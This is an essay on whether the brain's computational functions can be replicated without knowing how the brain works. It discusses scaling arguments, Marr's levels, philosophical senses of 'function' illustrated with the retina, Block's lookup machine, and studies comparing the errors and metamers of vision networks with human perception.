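# Whether the brain's computational functions can be replicated without knowing how the brain works

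## The question and the basic ideas behind it

A computational function of the brain is a mapping from inputs to outputs that the brain, or some part of it, carries out. For example, when light from a chair falls on the retina, the person can name the chair. Replicating such a function means building an artificial system that carries out the same mapping. Engineers have come close to this for a few abilities, including object recognition and conversation, without a complete theory of how the brain performs them. Researchers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and philosophy disagree about whether the brain's other functions can be replicated in the same way.

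Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is among those who conclude that AI will eventually do everything people can do, not just some of it. In an address at the University of Toronto, he called the brain "a biological computer" and asked why a digital one could not do the same things, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. In the longer extract in Shimabukuro (2025), he offers this as a one-sentence summary of his reasoning. The Decoder remarks that he relied more on intuition than on technical detail, which seems fair for a graduation speech.

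Other people add a historical argument. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built what they knew about the task into their systems, which helped for a while, but general methods that used far more computation later outperformed these systems. Taken together, the speech and this history give roughly the argument that networks learned to recognise objects and converse without anyone first understanding the brain, so the brain's other functions will follow, given enough compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system).

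### Four claims in one argument

That argument packs together four claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others:

- A machine could compute the function.
- Training could find that machine.
- Success with some functions extends to all of them.
- None of this needs knowledge of how the brain works.

Sutskever's remark about biological computers bears only on whether a machine could compute the function. If the brain is a physical device that computes, then at least one such device exists. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes a similar point in the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He says that the brain is the only existence proof of general intelligence we have, and that one can view it as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory. But a machine can exist in principle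 even if no practical search would find it. For example, a programmer can write a good cipher in a page of code, so a machine that unscrambles the messages certainly exists, but nobody expects training on examples of scrambled text to find the key.

Hassabis also makes the boldest claim that training could find the machine. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. If he is right, and if the brain's functions are such patterns, training can find all of them. His main support is the success of DeepMind's systems at Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins. Both problems had a clear objective and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator, and the same lecture lists these features as the ones that make a problem suitable for AI. He is more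 reserved in the interview, where he calls it "an open empirical question" whether scaling up existing models is enough to match the whole range of human cognition, and says he would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were needed.

Concluding that all of the brain's functions can be replicated because some have been means generalizing from a sample that isn't random, since engineers started with tasks where data were plentiful and success was easy to score. The sample may also be smaller than it looks. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, points out that a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories approximates only part of what the visual cortex does, because the same tissue also takes part in movement, prediction and learning. The claim that "networks can see" therefore combines one demonstrated function with several that nobody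 has demonstrated. The difficulty of a task for humans also doesn't indicate which functions will be replicated next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged", because the same systems excel on hard tests and fail at some basic tasks.

Sutton's cases are good evidence for a narrower claim than that researchers can do without knowledge of the brain. The knowledge that researchers built into their programs concerned chess, phonemes, the vocal tract, and their own impressions of how they think, and very little of it was neuroscience. Introspection turned out to be a poor guide, but that is little evidence that measurements of the brain would be too. Sutton also grants that modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, notably convolution, in which the network applies the same small filter at every position in an image.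 Somebody had to think of convolution, so whether the idea came from studying the brain matters to the claim that such knowledge is unnecessary.

### What it means to say that the brain computes

A device computes when its physical states stand for something and it turns some of those states into others according to a rule. A cash register's states stand for prices and its rule is addition, so if you enter 3 and 4, it shows 7.

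The brain's states are largely electrical. In the standard picture, as Carlsmith summarises it, a neuron sends a brief electrical impulse, or spike, down a fibre called an axon. Where the axon meets another neuron, at a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that make the second neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. The retina, a thin layer of neural tissue in the eye, performs the first stage of vision and sends its results onward through roughly a million axons. Saying that the retina computes means that the spikes in those axons depend on the incoming light in a way that could be written as a function, and that the rest of the brain uses them as information about the scene.

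Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that neural activity is computation, and the idea has had many versions since. It does not imply that the brain resembles a laptop, with a stored program in one place and a processor in another. It also leaves open whether a system that reproduced a function of the brain would feel anything.

### Parameters, training and compute

An artificial neural network also turns inputs into outputs. Its units are called neurons because biological neurons loosely inspired them. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a new number that depends on the total. These weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. A network that labels photographs takes in a long list of pixel values and produces a score for every possible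 label, but the scores are useless if the weights are chosen at random.

Training is the automatic adjustment of the parameters. In the simplest case, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process with other examples, millions or billions of times. The training signal is the score that this procedure improves. For a photograph classifier, the signal measures how far the labels are from the correct ones. For a language model, it is usually at first the error in predicting the next piece of text. Later, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, developers reward answers that people prefer, or solutions in mathematics and programming that they can verify as correct.

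Nobody tells an image network what an edge or a face is. Its first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and its deeper layers to combinations of these, such as faces, because weights that produce these responses improve the score. Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation and data into software that one would not otherwise know how to code directly. The argument from scale rests on this achievement. Engineers still picked the network's layout, the data and the training signal.

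Compute can mean a rate, in operations per second, which matters for running a system, or a total number of operations, which matters for training one. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He interviewed more than thirty experts for these estimates and still calls the science very far from settled. For comparison, the Fugaku supercomputer was already performing about 4×10^17 operations per second in 2020.

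The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 total operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine working at 10^15 operations per second would need about three thousand years to do that many. So if Carlsmith's best guess is anywhere near right, hardware fast enough to *run* a brain's worth of computation has existed for years. "Enough compute" therefore has to mean enough to find the right parameters, and we can't get that amount from an estimate of the brain's processing speed.

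### Marr's three levels

The claim that nobody needed to know "how the brain works" is hard to assess without specifying the kind of knowledge involved. The usual way to distinguish these kinds comes from David Marr, who studied vision at MIT. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he argued that scientists need to understand the nervous system at four nearly independent levels of description. He later used three levels, which became the standard version, and explained them using the example of a cash register.

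The top level describes what the device computes and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition meets shoppers' and shopkeepers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. One can work this out without opening the machine.

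The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. A cash register might store numbers in decimal, add the rightmost digits first, and carry when a column exceeds nine. It might instead convert the numbers to binary, add them, and convert the result back for the display. The customer would see the same total either way.

The bottom level is the hardware, such as the gears in an old cash register or the transistors in a newer one. The same algorithm can run on very different hardware. A child who adds two columns of figures from right to left, carrying as she goes, may be following the same steps as the cash register.

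The levels constrain each other somewhat, since some algorithms run better on certain hardware, but knowing one often isn't enough to work out the others. An engineer could build a working cash register from the top-level description alone, or copy one gear by gear without knowing that it adds.

Applying this to the brain makes the claim about knowledge easier to judge. The people who built object recognisers did not need to know the brain's hardware in detail, and mostly did not know its algorithm. But they may have relied on knowledge at the top level, because anyone who trains such a network has already decided that the input is a photograph, that the output is a label, and what counts as a mistake. Those decisions are fairly easy for sorting photographs, but nobody has yet made them for much of what brains do.

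### The main positions

Four positions dominate the debate. One is replication by scale, whose supporters want to build in only general methods of search and learning and rely on compute for the rest. Sutton is usually cited for this view. Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* answers a common objection to it by arguing that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that its equal is hard to build. He compares this to aeroplanes, which people built while birds were still largely a mystery.

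A second camp would replicate the brain's functions from partial knowledge of how it works. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes expects that researchers can identify a circuit's useful function and write their own code for it, even where the cells perform it in an extremely convoluted way.

Brain emulation copies the brain by measuring its structure and dynamics and reproducing them in a computer model. If the model reproduces how every relevant cell responds to signals and sends them on, it should match the brain's performance, even if it leaves out everything else about the cells. Carlsmith gives this reasoning but uses it only to estimate compute. Emulation needs an enormous amount of data about the brain but possibly very little insight into what the brain is doing.

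Finally, some people deny that replication is possible, and others doubt that it is feasible. *The modern phlogiston*, in The Conversation, objects that AI researchers expect a computed model of a natural phenomenon to be indistinguishable from the original, an expectation it calls "without precedent in science". Others accept that a suitable machine could exist but doubt that anyone could train it with feasible resources, and some of them cite a disputed mathematical proof. These objections need different answers. The first depends on whether a brain function is more like a fire or a sum, since a simulated fire doesn't burn anything, while computing a sum produces an actual sum.

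## What a computational function of the brain is

Whether simulating a brain function is enough to perform it depends partly on what "function" means. The word has at least four senses in this debate: a mathematical mapping, the part something plays in a larger capacity, the effect for which natural selection kept it, and the computation a mechanism performs. The retina is a good test case because researchers can record from it more easily than from most neural tissue. Each sense leads to a different description of what the retina does, so an engineer trying to replicate it would build a different device for each.

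### Four senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function assigns an output to every input in some set. The philosopher Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, describes how cognitive scientists use such functions. They propose that a system computes one, and then explain how computing it, in the system's normal surroundings, amounts to seeing, reaching or navigating. One of her examples is Marr's theory of edge detection. In the version that Marr and Hildreth set out, the visual system computes

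∇²G(x, y) ∗ I(x, y)

and looks for the places where the result is zero. Here I is the brightness of the image at each point, G is a bell-shaped blur, and ∇² measures how the slope of the brightness is changing. Suppose that blurring turns a sharp edge into a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5. The differences between neighbours are 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the differences between those are 1, 1, −1, −1. The sign flips halfway up the step, which is where the edge is.

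The formula isn't specific to eyes, so a camera with a short program can compute it too. Egan points out that whether computing it helps an animal see depends on the environment. In ours, sharp changes in brightness that appear at several degrees of blur usually mark a real boundary, such as a change in depth or surface angle.

The retina does more than filter edges, which engineers can already replicate. Its full mapping from light to spikes in the optic nerve is much harder to write down. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026) note in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* that standard models of what visual neurons respond to still miss nonlinear effects, meaning responses that are not weighted sums of the light. They traced two of these effects to the outer retina and found that both matter for natural scenes.

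*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) introduced the causal-role sense, in which a part's function is something it can do that helps to explain some capacity of the larger system. A part's function therefore depends on which capacity one wants to explain. The heart's function is to pump, relative to an explanation of how the body circulates blood. Someone could also cite the heart's ability to throb to explain the noises of the circulatory system. Cummins replies that this explanation has little point, because throbbing is almost the same kind of thing as the noise. He grants that it differs from the explanation of circulation only in degree.

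The retina has several computational functions, depending on which capacity is being explained. For seeing shapes, it supplies a sharpened image. For a frog's escape from a looming object, it supplies a burst of synchronised oscillations among certain ganglion cells, the cells that send the retina's output to the brain. Gollisch and Meister (2010), in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, describe an experiment in which frogs stopped escaping once a drug had suppressed these oscillations. For keeping the body clock in step with day and night, the retina supplies the overall level of light, which a small group of ganglion cells senses directly using a pigment called melanopsin. According to the review *Burning the candle at both ends*, animals that lost these cells through genetic manipulation could no longer synchronise their clocks, and their pupils responded poorly to light. In mammals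 this synchronisation depends entirely on light-sensitive proteins in the retina (Buhr and Van Gelder, 2026, *Non-visual opsins and their role in circadian photoentrainment*). An artificial retina that delivered a perfect picture but didn't signal the overall light level could therefore leave its owner's body clock permanently out of step with day and night.

A third tradition defines a thing's function by its history. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, uses a broader notion that also covers words and tools. On her account, a thing's proper functions are roughly the effects that helped its ancestors get copied in preference to their competitors. A thing can have a proper function it cannot perform. Millikan's example is a deaf ear, which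 still has the function of enabling hearing. Cummins's definition rules this out, because it requires a part to be capable of performing its function. A retina whose rods have died has lost the function of detecting dim light in Cummins's sense, but in Millikan's sense it still has that function and cannot perform it.

How we define a function affects what a replica should copy. Cones, the daylight receptors, take tens of milliseconds to respond, and in that time a well-served tennis ball travels about two metres. Gollisch and Meister explain that the retina partly makes up for this delay by keeping the wave of activity among its ganglion cells level with the moving object, or even at its front edge. When the object turns sharply, however, the activity carries straight on for a few tens of milliseconds before it catches up. A faithful replica has to reproduce this overshoot if the function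 is the mapping from light to spikes. But if the function is whatever evolution favoured, and evolution favoured knowing where the prey is, the overshoot is an error that a replica should avoid.

It is hard to establish what evolution favoured, though. *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* describes one influential hypothesis, efficient coding, which holds that sensory neurons exploit regularities in natural scenes to transmit information using as little energy as possible. It accounts for several features of ganglion cells, but a recent test on primates gave it only partial support. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* reports that four types of cell changed roughly as the theory predicted when shown natural movies. The theory also predicted that the change would remove the predictable part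 of the signal, but in three of the four types it did little to remove it. Millikan also denies that a biological device ever has a single proper function. Detecting a moving speck leads to catching an insect, which leads to a meal, and each step is a function of the same circuit.

In the mechanistic sense, the word applies only to things that compute. On Gualtiero Piccinini's account, summarised in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, a physical system computes if it meets two conditions. It must be a mechanism that contributes to an organism's goals, or an artefact with a comparable job. That job must include transforming signals by a rule that depends only on differences between parts of the signals. The signals don't have to stand for anything, which makes the account looser than the usual definition of computing. But the system needs a job, so clouds don't qualify, even though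 Cummins's definition gives them the function of producing rain in the rain cycle.

How the retina handles very dim light fits Piccinini's description well. A single photon changes the voltage of a rod by about a thousandth of a volt, and all the rods are electrically noisy. The next cell collects signals from tens of rods. Simply adding them would hide the photon's signal in the noise, so the connection first filters each rod's signal over time and blocks anything below a threshold. In mice, this discards between half and three quarters of the photon signals, according to the studies that Gollisch and Meister review, but it removes so much noise that the cell detects light better overall. Described this way, the retina filters, thresholds and adds signals, which a replica could do with transistors.

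Philosophers still disagree about which notion of function biology needs. Millikan sees no point in arguing over which single analysis is correct, and finds uses for both Cummins's notion and her own. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how brains operate rely on an idea of normal functioning that Cummins's original definition doesn't supply. An engineer building a replica doesn't have to settle this. The engineer builds a mapping, so the mathematical sense of function is the basic one for replication. But the retina carries out many mappings at once, and the other senses give reasons for choosing one of them.

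### A definition that a system can fail

Choosing a mapping takes several decisions, which Millikan illustrates with a washing machine. Before anyone can analyse how it works, they have to specify that the output of interest is clean clothes and not the rattling of dishes in the cupboard. They also have to specify what it may receive (electricity at the right voltage, and clothes that aren't soaked in wet tar) and under what conditions it runs, such as upright on a level floor. Examining the machine alone isn't enough to make these decisions. A buyer can look up the designer's intentions in the manual, but brains, as Cummins notes, have no designer.

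Millikan's requirements cover inputs, outputs and operating conditions, taken here as limits on time, energy and data. Testing a replica also requires a standard of success and a decision about whether to replicate the ability to learn. The table gives one reasonable version of these five parts for recognising objects and attempts the same for seeing.

| Part of the definition | Recognising objects | Seeing |
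|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Still photographs, each showing one main object from a thousand listed categories | Changing light at both eyes, from night to noon, while the eyes, the head and the surroundings move |
| Outputs | One category name per photograph | Judgements of what is where, plus guidance for reaching, catching and walking; possibly pupil size and the timing of the body clock |
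| Standard of success | The correct name as often as a test group of people gives it | Unsettled: true judgements, successful action, or the same judgements as people, illusions included |
| Limits on time, energy and data | One second per photograph; no limit on energy or training examples | Fast enough to guide movement; whether a brain's energy use and experience are also limits is open |
| Learning | Excluded: only the finished ability counts | Unsettled: people learn to recognise new things, and adjust to new glasses, throughout life |

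The definition of recognising objects is narrow, but it is clear whether a system satisfies it. "Seeing" doesn't yet have such a definition. One could write several, and a system might satisfy one but not another.

Whether a very simple replica is good enough can depend on the range of inputs. On the classical view, ganglion cells are linear filters, meaning that their response is a weighted sum of the light falling on each point. Experiments with artificial patterns, such as fine gratings, showed that several types of cell don't behave this way. But neighbouring points in natural images tend to be about equally bright, so the 2021 paper *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* examines how much the departures matter outside the laboratory. A linear filter might pass as a replica on blurry scenes and fail on gratings. Carvalho and Lampinen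 (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, compare the general problem to studying the heart only in people lying down. The measurements would be reliable but would leave out most of the variation that the heart evolved to cope with.

A mapping from inputs to outputs doesn't include limits on time or data, so these are easy to forget. Two systems can give the same answers even if one needs a second and the other an hour, but only the faster one could return a serve. Carvalho and Lampinen cite evidence that the amount of data mice need varies greatly between tasks. In a standard laboratory task with two choices, mice typically needed 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to reach about 67 percent accuracy. In a maze with 63 junctions, which they could explore freely, they found an efficient route to a reward after about ten rewards and a few hours. That is roughly a thousand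 times faster, although the tasks are different enough that the ratio shouldn't be taken too literally. A definition that requires a system to "learn as quickly as a mouse" therefore needs to specify the task and the setting.

What one has to build depends heavily on whether the function includes learning. If it doesn't, the target is a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, such as photographs to names. If it does, the output depends on the whole history of experience as well as the present input. Engineers can separate learning from the mapping by training a network and then freezing its parameters. The neuroscientist Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, objects to applying this separation to the brain. He argues that a modeller decides which quantities to treat as fixed parameters and which as changing variables, whereas in the brain the strengths of the connections change too,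 by processes of their own. He is right that a frozen brain is an abstraction. It can still be useful, since a person's ability to name a chair hardly changes over an afternoon, but it leaves out the ability to learn the name of a new kind of chair.

### Why the brain has no ready-made list of functions

Claiming that machines will replicate every brain function seems to require a list of those functions. One possible list is the set of categories used in psychology textbooks, such as memory, attention and emotion. These categories are much older than neuroscience, however, and may not match how the brain divides its work. The debate over which mental categories correspond to anything in the brain is called cognitive ontology.

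The same tissue can have more than one computational function. Gollisch and Meister give the example of the AII amacrine cell in the retina. In dim light, it passes signals from the rods into the pathway that the cones use. In daylight, it seems to help detect approaching objects by inhibiting ganglion cells when something is only moving sideways. In this second role, it carries signals in the opposite direction.

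Larger regions raise the same difficulty. The medial temporal lobe is best known for its role in memory, and for years researchers disagreed about whether it also takes part in perception. Some found that damage to it made people worse at picking the odd one out from a set of complex images, while others found no such effect. Carvalho and Lampinen describe how Bonnen and colleagues explained the conflict by running the images from the earlier experiments through a trained vision network. People needed the region only when the network's internal description of the images was not enough to find the odd one out. Different laboratories had meant different things by "complex". The region does seem to contribute to some tasks that a textbook would classify as perception, but showing this required a more exact definition of the task.

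The categories can also lump different processes together. In another study that Carvalho and Lampinen discuss, people who searched for objects in a virtual home later recalled them better than people told to memorise them. A theory of "memory" based on deliberate memorising would not account for this. Carvalho and Lampinen also cite work by Collins suggesting that behaviour that looks like learning from rewards may come from working memory combined with simple association. Tests can distinguish these explanations only if they use more than two or three items.

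Several researchers have drawn general conclusions from findings of this kind. The psychologist Russell Poldrack has questioned whether activity in a region can identify a mental process when many tasks activate that region. Michael Anderson uses the term "neural reuse" for the idea that brains put existing circuits to new purposes, so that most regions serve many tasks. In 2022, Luiz Pessoa and colleagues went further and urged neuroscientists to stop organising their work around categories such as attention and emotion, and to begin with complex behaviours.

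One can reply that a builder needs none of this, because a function can be defined by behaviour alone, without knowing where in the brain it happens or whether it happens in one place. Egan's discussion of eye movements provides an example. People can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must keep some record of where the eyes are pointing. In the model she describes, it adds up movement commands, so after a movement of 3 degrees to the right and another of 1 degree to the left, the total is 2 degrees to the right. This is integration, in the sense used in calculus, and one can define it without mentioning neurons. Researchers know roughly where the integrator is, in the brainstem, but the definition would be just as clear if they didn't.

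Some philosophers object that a model like this explains an ability only as far as its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism. Egan disagrees, but even if those philosophers are right about explanation, a builder may want only to reproduce the behaviour. The reply is therefore sound for any function that someone has defined. The disagreement about categories then matters less than it first seems, because someone can specify a task that requires attention without finding "attention" in the brain.

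Defining functions by behaviour helps less with the claim about *all* functions, because behaviour can be divided up in endlessly many ways and no survey of the brain will show when the list is complete. Such definitions also need more than examples. In *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, Guest and Martin warn that listing some stimuli and responses without specifying the operation that connects them doesn't advance a formal theory of an ability. They discuss the term "cognitive map", which researchers apply to navigation, to memory for events and sometimes to abstract knowledge. Some researchers use it for an ability that needs explaining, and others use it for the explanation. Guest and Martin would reserve it for the ability, such as finding the way back to a goal from the visible arrangement of landmarks. Defining the term that way would make it possible to at least begin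 filling in the table.

### Functions that resist definition

Some things that brains do are hard to express as mappings, even if one no longer tries to locate them in the brain. Mood, sleep and the regulation of the body are the obvious candidates, and they are hard to express this way for different reasons.

Bodily regulation has clear inputs and outputs, but some of the outputs are physical effects, so the comparison with a simulated fire applies to them. For example, one can describe the setting of the body clock as a mapping from the history of light at the eye to a shift in the clock. The review *The Mammalian Circadian Time-keeping System* explains that the melanopsin cells add up brightness over long periods, which fits this description. But the clock matters because hormones and body temperature follow it. A program that computed the right shift would replicate the control of the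 process but not these physical effects.

In Piccinini's account, computation is supposed to be independent of its medium, so the same rule could apply to signals made of something else. This is in tension with the fact that what an organ contributes to an animal often depends on what the organ is made of. *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* (2022) argues that the tension can be resolved and that physical systems can have the function of computing. Maley argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that the requirement of medium independence defeats the account. For replication, it is usually enough to specify whether one claims to reproduce the signal or its physical effect.

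Mood is harder, because it isn't a response to any particular input. Light does affect it. According to the same review, rodent studies have traced connections from the melanopsin cells to deep brain regions through which lighting influences mood and alertness. But a low mood shows mostly in how an animal or a person responds to everything else. The retina has a much simpler case of the same input producing a different output. Gollisch and Meister report that in salamanders, a sudden shift of the image at the edge of the visual field makes some ganglion cells switch, for a few tenths of a second, from signalling that their patch has darkened to signalling that it has brightened.

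A function can describe mood if it includes a state. It then maps the present input and the present state to an output and a new state. But somebody has to decide which features of the brain make up the state, and what would count as getting the function right. A wrong label on a photograph is easy to spot, but it is far from clear what would make a mood mistaken, or a simulated one inaccurate.

Researchers disagree even about the purpose of sleep. Millikan remarks that living matter doesn't come with instructions about which changes are changes of state and which are damage or wear. The tiredness of someone who has been awake for twenty hours could be either. A program that maps hours awake and time of day to the chance that a person is asleep would be easy to write, but it would reproduce only the timing of sleep. If sleep strengthens memories, as many researchers believe, it is part of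 learning, and a replica that learns needs something that serves the same function. If sleep clears waste from the tissue, a machine that produces no such waste doesn't need an equivalent.

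## What counts as replicating a function

Once someone has defined a function, they still have to decide how much a replica must have in common with the brain. Take a girl who answers ten subtraction problems and gets eight right. The other two require borrowing, which she hasn't learned, so she takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and 52 − 38 comes out as 26. A program could resemble her in five ways, each more demanding than the last:

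- It gets the same score, eight out of ten, but may fail on different problems.
- It gives the same ten answers, including the 26. This is output equivalence.
- It gets those answers by the same algorithm, going column by column and always subtracting the smaller digit. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this strong equivalence.
- It represents the numbers internally as her brain does, so that numbers with similar patterns of activity in her brain also have similar patterns in the program.
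- It has the same mechanism, with parts that correspond to her neurons and act on one another in the same way.

Answers alone can establish only output equivalence, because a program that had stored the ten answers would give them too. Pylyshyn suggested looking at response times, among other things. If the girl works column by column, she should take longer on long numbers than on short ones, but looking up a stored answer need not take longer for long numbers. Such evidence is indirect, though. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object, they take longer the further one drawing has been turned. Many psychologists concluded that people rotate a mental image, but Pylyshyn doubted it.

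Two systems can be alike in one of these ways but not in another, because very different physical systems can carry out the same function, a thesis called multiple realisability. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for it in the 1960s using the example of pain. An octopus could be in pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours, so pain can't simply be one kind of state of the human brain. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and both show the time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. If the thesis is true, an engineer can replicate a function without copying neurons, but nobody can infer how a system works from its function alone.

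### Block's conversation machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that behaves intelligently without doing anything we would call thinking. Its programmers set a limit on the length of a conversation, say an hour, and write down every sensible conversation that fits within it. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. It can keep this up for the whole hour just by looking up lines. Block concluded that behaving intelligently isn't enough to make something intelligent.

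The machine shows that two systems can give equally good outputs over an enormous range of inputs and have nothing else in common. But if the function is to give sensible replies for up to an hour, the machine replicates it. Anyone who objects has to add a requirement to the definition, such as a particular algorithm or a limit on memory.

A common objection is that no such table could physically exist. Suppose the judge can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn. After 30 turns there are 1,000^30, or 10^90, possible sequences of remarks. The table needs a reply for each, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block thought this objection was irrelevant because he was asking what intelligence is, not what anyone could build.

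The reply is much stronger when the question is about real machines. A system that fits in a building and copes with long, varied conversations must compute most of its responses, because a table of them all would be too large to store. Good behaviour over a wide enough range therefore rules out pure look-up, although it doesn't show which of many algorithms the system uses. Look-up remains possible when the range is narrow. For example, the nine squares of noughts and crosses can be filled in fewer than 20,000 ways, so a program could play perfectly from a small table.

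### Object recognition: scores and errors

Researchers have compared trained networks with people most thoroughly on object recognition, in the narrow sense of choosing one category for a still picture. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that current models match or exceed human accuracy on clear images. Many now do so on difficult images too. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than the human observers, who were right about 72 percent of the time.

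A separate question is whether networks make the same mistakes as people, and Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a benchmark for this, model-vs-human, in 2021. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. People see each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise meant to cut short further processing, and then choose one of 16 categories such as bear, boat or chair. The images include sketches, silhouettes and photographs distorted in a dozen ways, for example by added noise or inverted colours. A network classifies the same images.

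Simply counting how often two observers are both right or both wrong would be misleading, because two very accurate observers agree most of the time whatever their mistakes are. The benchmark therefore uses a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a network each get 90 out of 100 images right. By chance they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the images. If five of their ten mistakes fall on the same images, they actually agree on 0.90, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A κ of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

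Pairs of people score 0.43 on average, so people share only some of their mistakes. A network shouldn't have to agree with a person more than other people do, so this score is a fair standard for it. Buckner (2021) warns in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that researchers often compare machines with an inflated idea of human competence. Measuring people in the same way is a good safeguard against this.

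Before 2026, the highest score on the benchmark was 0.31, for Google's image generator Imagen. Some researchers had suggested that Imagen's errors resembled people's because it had learned to generate images rather than only to label them. Wolff and colleagues noticed that it also shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the images before giving them to an ordinary classifier, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.37 with no further training. They argue that the human visual system also passes on little fine detail in a fifth of a second, so blurring gives the network roughly the information that people had.

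The blurring also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, which is the human average. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on the benchmark is 0.674, which a classifier can reach only at 67 percent accuracy. As accuracy approaches 100 percent, error consistency has to approach zero, because a system that makes no mistakes can't share ours. So beyond a certain point, a network that sees better than people can't also see as they do.

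The most recent results are mixed. In the silhouette test, the average consistency between two people was 0.489. Four commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded that figure and were also more accurate than people. The other 30 models that were more accurate than people scored lower on consistency, typically about 78 percent of the human figure. Xu and colleagues tested models on the older benchmark's distorted photographs, and none came close to the agreement between people. The two studies used different models and different images, so their results don't contradict each other.

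I would not read too much into the four successes, as 80 silhouettes is a small sample.

The silhouettes and the people's answers have also been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them. The resemblance also did not extend across tasks. Athreya and Malladi also asked the models to pick the odd one out among colours or objects, and to count the colours in a scatterplot. A model's rank on one task only weakly predicted its rank on another. People lose track somewhere between six and twelve colours, and no family of models showed that limit.

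Error consistency also does not establish full output equivalence, because it records only whether each answer is right. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, they count as agreeing. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers give the same wrong answer. On mildly distorted images, several models came close to the human level. On the most severely distorted images, people were only guessing, so agreement with them would be uninformative.

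For some tasks, people share hardly any pattern of errors for a model to reproduce. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* describes a 2025 model that judges with 96 percent accuracy whether two shapes are the same. Its error consistency with two groups of people was 0.01 and 0.08, but the groups also agreed only weakly with each other. A definition that requires "the same outputs as people" has to specify which people and how much the outputs may differ.

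### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Tests of this kind use images that researchers chose in advance. Another approach is to find images that a network treats as identical and check whether people do too. Two physically different stimuli that a system can't distinguish are called metamers. For instance, a screen mixes red and green light to make a yellow that looks the same to us as pure yellow light.

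Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded the activity that a photograph, say of a bird, produced at one stage of a network. Then they adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Later stages receive only what this stage passes on, so the network also labelled the adjusted image "bird".

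If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should also see a bird. The two main vision experiments covered ten networks and used 16 categories, with 21 or 22 participants in each experiment. Participants could often recognise metamers from the early stages, but they did little better than guessing on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. The result was the same for two speech networks, tested with 20 listeners who had to identify one of 793 words.

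Changing the training helped only partly. Networks trained without labels failed in much the same way, as did networks trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images altered to make it misclassify them, helped most, but people still found the late-stage metamers harder to recognise than natural images. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, which suggests that each network has peculiarities that the task doesn't require.

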